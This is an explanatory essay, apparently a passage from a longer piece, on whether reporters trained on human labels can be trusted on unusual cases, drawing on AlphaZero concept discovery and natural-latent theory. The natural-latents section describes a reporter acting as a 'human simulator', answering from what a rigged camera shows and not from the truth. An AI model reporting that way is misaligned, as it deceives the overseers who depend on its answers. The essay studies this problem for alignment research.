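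1. People label the easy set, for example all plans that use only one of the vault's locks.
2. The method produces a reporter, which says "yes" to some new cases. By the first guarantee, it is right about all of them.
3. The researcher adds these cases to the labelled set.
4. She applies the method again to the larger set, perhaps with new sensors and a new predictor, and keeps repeating the process.

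If she can always find a predictor that computes something useful, the process can stop only when it has covered every case. A few labels for simple plans would then determine the right answer for every plan, however strange.

This seems too optimistic, because people don't extend their concepts to unusual cases by looking at the facts alone. Suppose the organiser of a paragliding event divides pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Until now, all the licensed pilots have been experienced and all the unlicensed ones have been beginners. Then a very experienced pilot arrives from abroad without a local licence. The organiser could put her in either group, and the better choice depends on whether the groups are meant to satisfy the law or to prevent accidents.

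Suppose a plan turns the diamond into its own mirror image, atom by atom. The owner would probably not mind. But if a surgical robot did the same to a dog, every organ would look healthy, yet the dog would starve because its molecules would have the wrong handedness to digest food on Earth. An owner who has never heard of molecular handedness couldn't have covered this in her labels. Moving or rotating either one is harmless, but mirror-imaging is harmless only for the diamond, because people want different things from diamonds and dogs. A reporter would need information about what people want to handle both cases correctly, and it is hard to see how plain factual labels about simple cases could provide it.

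### Where the argument can fail

This argument makes a guaranteed method look implausible, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible. One weakness is that a concept doesn't have to apply in every case. If a plan grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust in the vault, there may be no fact about whether the diamond is still there. The owner only needs a plan under which the diamond is clearly safe, so she can reject all the doubtful ones. The argument covers only questions with definite answers, so the cases that the repeated process eventually reaches shouldn't include doubtful ones. Anyone who includes them should also doubt that a suitable predictor will always exist.

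The reporter would still need a way to identify the doubtful cases. It could abstain when a case is too different from the labelled ones. In the paragliding example, if licences and experience have always gone together in the labelled cases, it might abstain on a pilot with only one of them. But every new case differs in some way, and a reporter that abstained whenever the diamond was in a new corner of the vault would be useless. A rule against mirror images would deal with the dog, but the next strange transformation would need its own rule.

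The labels don't show which differences matter. If the unlicensed pilots so far were John, Sarah and Kelly, the labels fit "unlicensed" and "named John, Sarah or Kelly" equally well. Ordinary machine learning methods favour some patterns over others, which usually resolves the ambiguity correctly but isn't guaranteed to.

A Bayesian objection to the repetition is that someone who has drawn every correct inference from her data can't learn more by generating new examples from her own conclusions. The labels added in step 3 therefore contain no information that wasn't already in the human labels, the sensor data and the method's assumptions. This is right, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the repetition might be a slow way of working out what the original data implied, much as a long proof works out what the axioms imply. It is still an open question how much the original data implied.

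A perfect guarantee is unrealistic. If each round has a 99% chance of adding only correct labels, and the rounds are independent, the chance that 100 rounds contain no mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Requiring two reporters to agree would cut an error rate of 1% to 0.01% if their errors were independent, but reporters trained on the same labels may well make the same errors. The process could also continue forever without achieving much, because each round could meet the requirement to cover at least one new case by adding only videos with one more blank frame at the end.

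Labels for easy cases support claims about hard cases only with an assumption about how the concept extends from one to the other. A researcher who uses a truth probe on questions nobody can answer is making such an assumption and should state it.

### Chess concepts without names

People can't label even the easy cases of a concept they lack. The best-known attempt to find such concepts used AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which learned by playing against itself. In earlier work, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many correspondences between the program's internal states and human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. But a search that starts from human concepts can't find concepts that people lack.

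Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the team compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it had considered. They looked for a direction v along which the chosen line scored at least as high at every step:

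v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations after t steps of the better and worse lines. Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these they reversed the inequality. They also favoured directions that use few of the network's units, to keep irrelevant information out.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes the checks in detail. The team first tried the method on concepts with human labels. In one late layer, the inequalities held for 99% of new examples when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for concepts taken from another chess program, Stockfish.

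To find new concepts, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training. They then applied two filters.

The first stage tested teachability. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained this student to imitate the final version on some of the positions, then tested it on others. They compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

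The other filter tested for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted the main patterns of activation from each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its direction better than the patterns from human games did, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 directions, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

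"Novel" here means only that something is absent from human games. In the late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for human games, although the board positions were about equally varied. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't, but people may already have thought of it. For example, a grandmaster might know a kind of plan well but never play it because she thinks it is too slow.

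In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by taking a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and say that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

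### What the grandmasters learned

In the final check, four of the world's best grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in some examples and tried further positions. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters seemed to get better at finding AlphaZero's moves, and that their comments showed they understood and appreciated its plans.

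This kind of check doesn't require a name for the concept or a list of human labels. The direction v picks out a group of positions. If v is meaningless, the positions have nothing useful in common, and studying some of them shouldn't help with the others. If someone who studies some of them does get better at the others, that is evidence that the positions share something people can learn. The check isn't circular, because studying the positions could have failed to help.

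Another advantage of chess is that people can check whether a move is good by playing on or by analysing the position with a different program. The study measured the grandmasters' agreement with AlphaZero's own choices, which is the right way to test whether they learned its approach. Using that agreement to judge whether the approach is good chess would be circular, because it would assume that AlphaZero's choices are good.

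An improvement could also come from the grandmasters getting used to the puzzles, or picking up AlphaZero's general style rather than a particular concept. The student network experiment had a control for this. The network learned a concept's positions faster from examples of that concept than from random positions, although the concept examples also made it somewhat better on random ones. The same control for people would need a second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, and four players are too few for that. Even a clear result would leave a version of the grue problem, because a grandmaster may have learned a different rule that picks the same moves in the positions tested.

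### When the feature works but nobody understands it

Outside games, measurements can sometimes serve the same purpose as solved positions. In a 2020 competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted about two thirds of the test proteins' structures as accurately as experiments could determine them. Researchers could use the experimental results to check its predictions, but not to determine what the network had learned about proteins.

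*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) is about this gap between prediction and understanding. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Researchers use the name for networks that succeed through a quirk of their data. Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" is a network that succeeds through a feature that does generalise, but for which no scientist has a concept.

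Boge doesn't say that the network has the concept either. Even on a modest account, concepts are stable, open to revision and easy to recombine. A dog seems to recombine concepts when it treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat. Networks may have only "functional concept proxies", parts that serve some of the functions of a concept but break down in ways that a real concept wouldn't.

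A Clever Hans network relies on a spurious cue, while an Actually Smart one relies on a real pattern that people haven't recognized. Their activations may not distinguish them, because both networks use predictive features that nobody can name, but testing on new data can. A network that detects a disease from a mark left by one hospital's scanner should fail on another hospital's images, while one that uses a real sign of the disease should still work. Such a test can establish that an unnamed feature is worth studying, but people still have to work out what it is.

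Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, "smartphone" has become a human concept within the last century. A plan that four grandmasters can use but struggle to describe is probably somewhere between human and non-human, though they may eventually succeed in describing it.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for such cases. The words would name either machine concepts that people need to learn or precise human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good new word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they created one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

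With new words, people would not have to force every feature into the nearest human category. But both demonstrations concern things that people already understand and can measure. A word for an unfamiliar machine concept would need some other check, such as whether people who learn it from examples can predict what the model will do in new cases. Without one, people might use the word confidently while meaning something quite different from what the model represents.

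### Natural latents

All of this would be easier if there were some assurance that a machine's concepts can be translated into human ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that translation is possible under certain conditions. A latent variable is something that a system infers rather than observes. Suppose that systems A and B assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

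- Mediation: Λ accounts for everything that connects the observations. For someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each set of observations is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled into equilibrium. Measuring the molecules in either of two distant parts of the gas reveals the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the details of one part give no further information about those of the other.

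If Λ is natural, then any variable that B uses to explain the same connection must determine Λ. B's variable also satisfies mediation, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. The value of Λ worked out from X₁ is then independent of the value worked out from X₂. These are the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so knowing B's variable fixes Λ.

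Wentworth and Lorell also show that no other kind of mediating variable has this guarantee. B could use either X₁ or X₂ as its variable, so the guarantee holds only if A's variable can be recovered from each one alone.

The conditions are strict, and many sets of observations have no natural latent, but the theorem also covers approximate cases. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two results differ only about 2% of the time, so either batch is almost always enough to recover "the more common side".

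Approximation is a problem for the diamond, however. Let X₁ be the camera's picture, X₂ the reading of a scale under the diamond, and Λ whether the diamond is there. Suppose the scale is always right, but when the camera shows a diamond, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a thief has taken the diamond and rigged the picture. A picture showing the diamond then leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about Λ, so Λ is very nearly a natural latent.

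B could still use "what the camera shows" as its variable. This satisfies mediation and allows exactly the same predictions about the camera and the scale. It also determines Λ to within 0.0015 bits, as the theorem guarantees. But all the remaining uncertainty comes from cases where a thief has rigged the camera. B's variable is in effect the human simulator's answer, which a guarantee about the average doesn't rule out.

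The theorem falls short of a working translator in two more ways. It shows that B's variable determines A's, but the function connecting them could be as complicated as the enormous dictionary that Christiano and colleagues worried about. It also assumes that both systems make the same predictions, whereas asking a system questions is most worthwhile when it predicts better than we do.

### Convergence between networks

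Some evidence suggests that different systems tend to develop similar concepts anyway. Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already divide up the world much as adults do. Researchers have also found many human-like concepts in neural networks, and can sometimes get parts of separately trained networks to work together. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that networks' representations are becoming more alike as the networks improve, even when one network is trained on images and another on text.

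Nearly all of these networks learn from photographs, text and code that people made, and they have similar designs and training methods. They may therefore be converging on patterns in human records rather than on the only sensible way to describe the world. Photographs show objects at a scale that people can see, and text describes them in categories that people find useful. Networks trained on data from very different scales or instruments might converge on something else. Agreement between networks, like agreement between two judges trained on similar text, is much less informative when it has a common source.

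AlphaZero is better evidence, because it developed many human chess concepts without seeing any human games. People and AlphaZero shared the rules of chess and the aim of winning, so this supports convergence between systems that face the same task. But AlphaZero also had the directions that couldn't be reconstructed as well from human games, so even a shared task doesn't guarantee that all concepts will match.

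Researchers may not find the same concepts in two networks even if the networks' representations are similar, since even autoencoders trained on a single network mostly found different features from one another. To test whether "capital city" translates from one network to another, a researcher would have to fit the translation on familiar cities and then try it on exceptions such as Amsterdam and The Hague.
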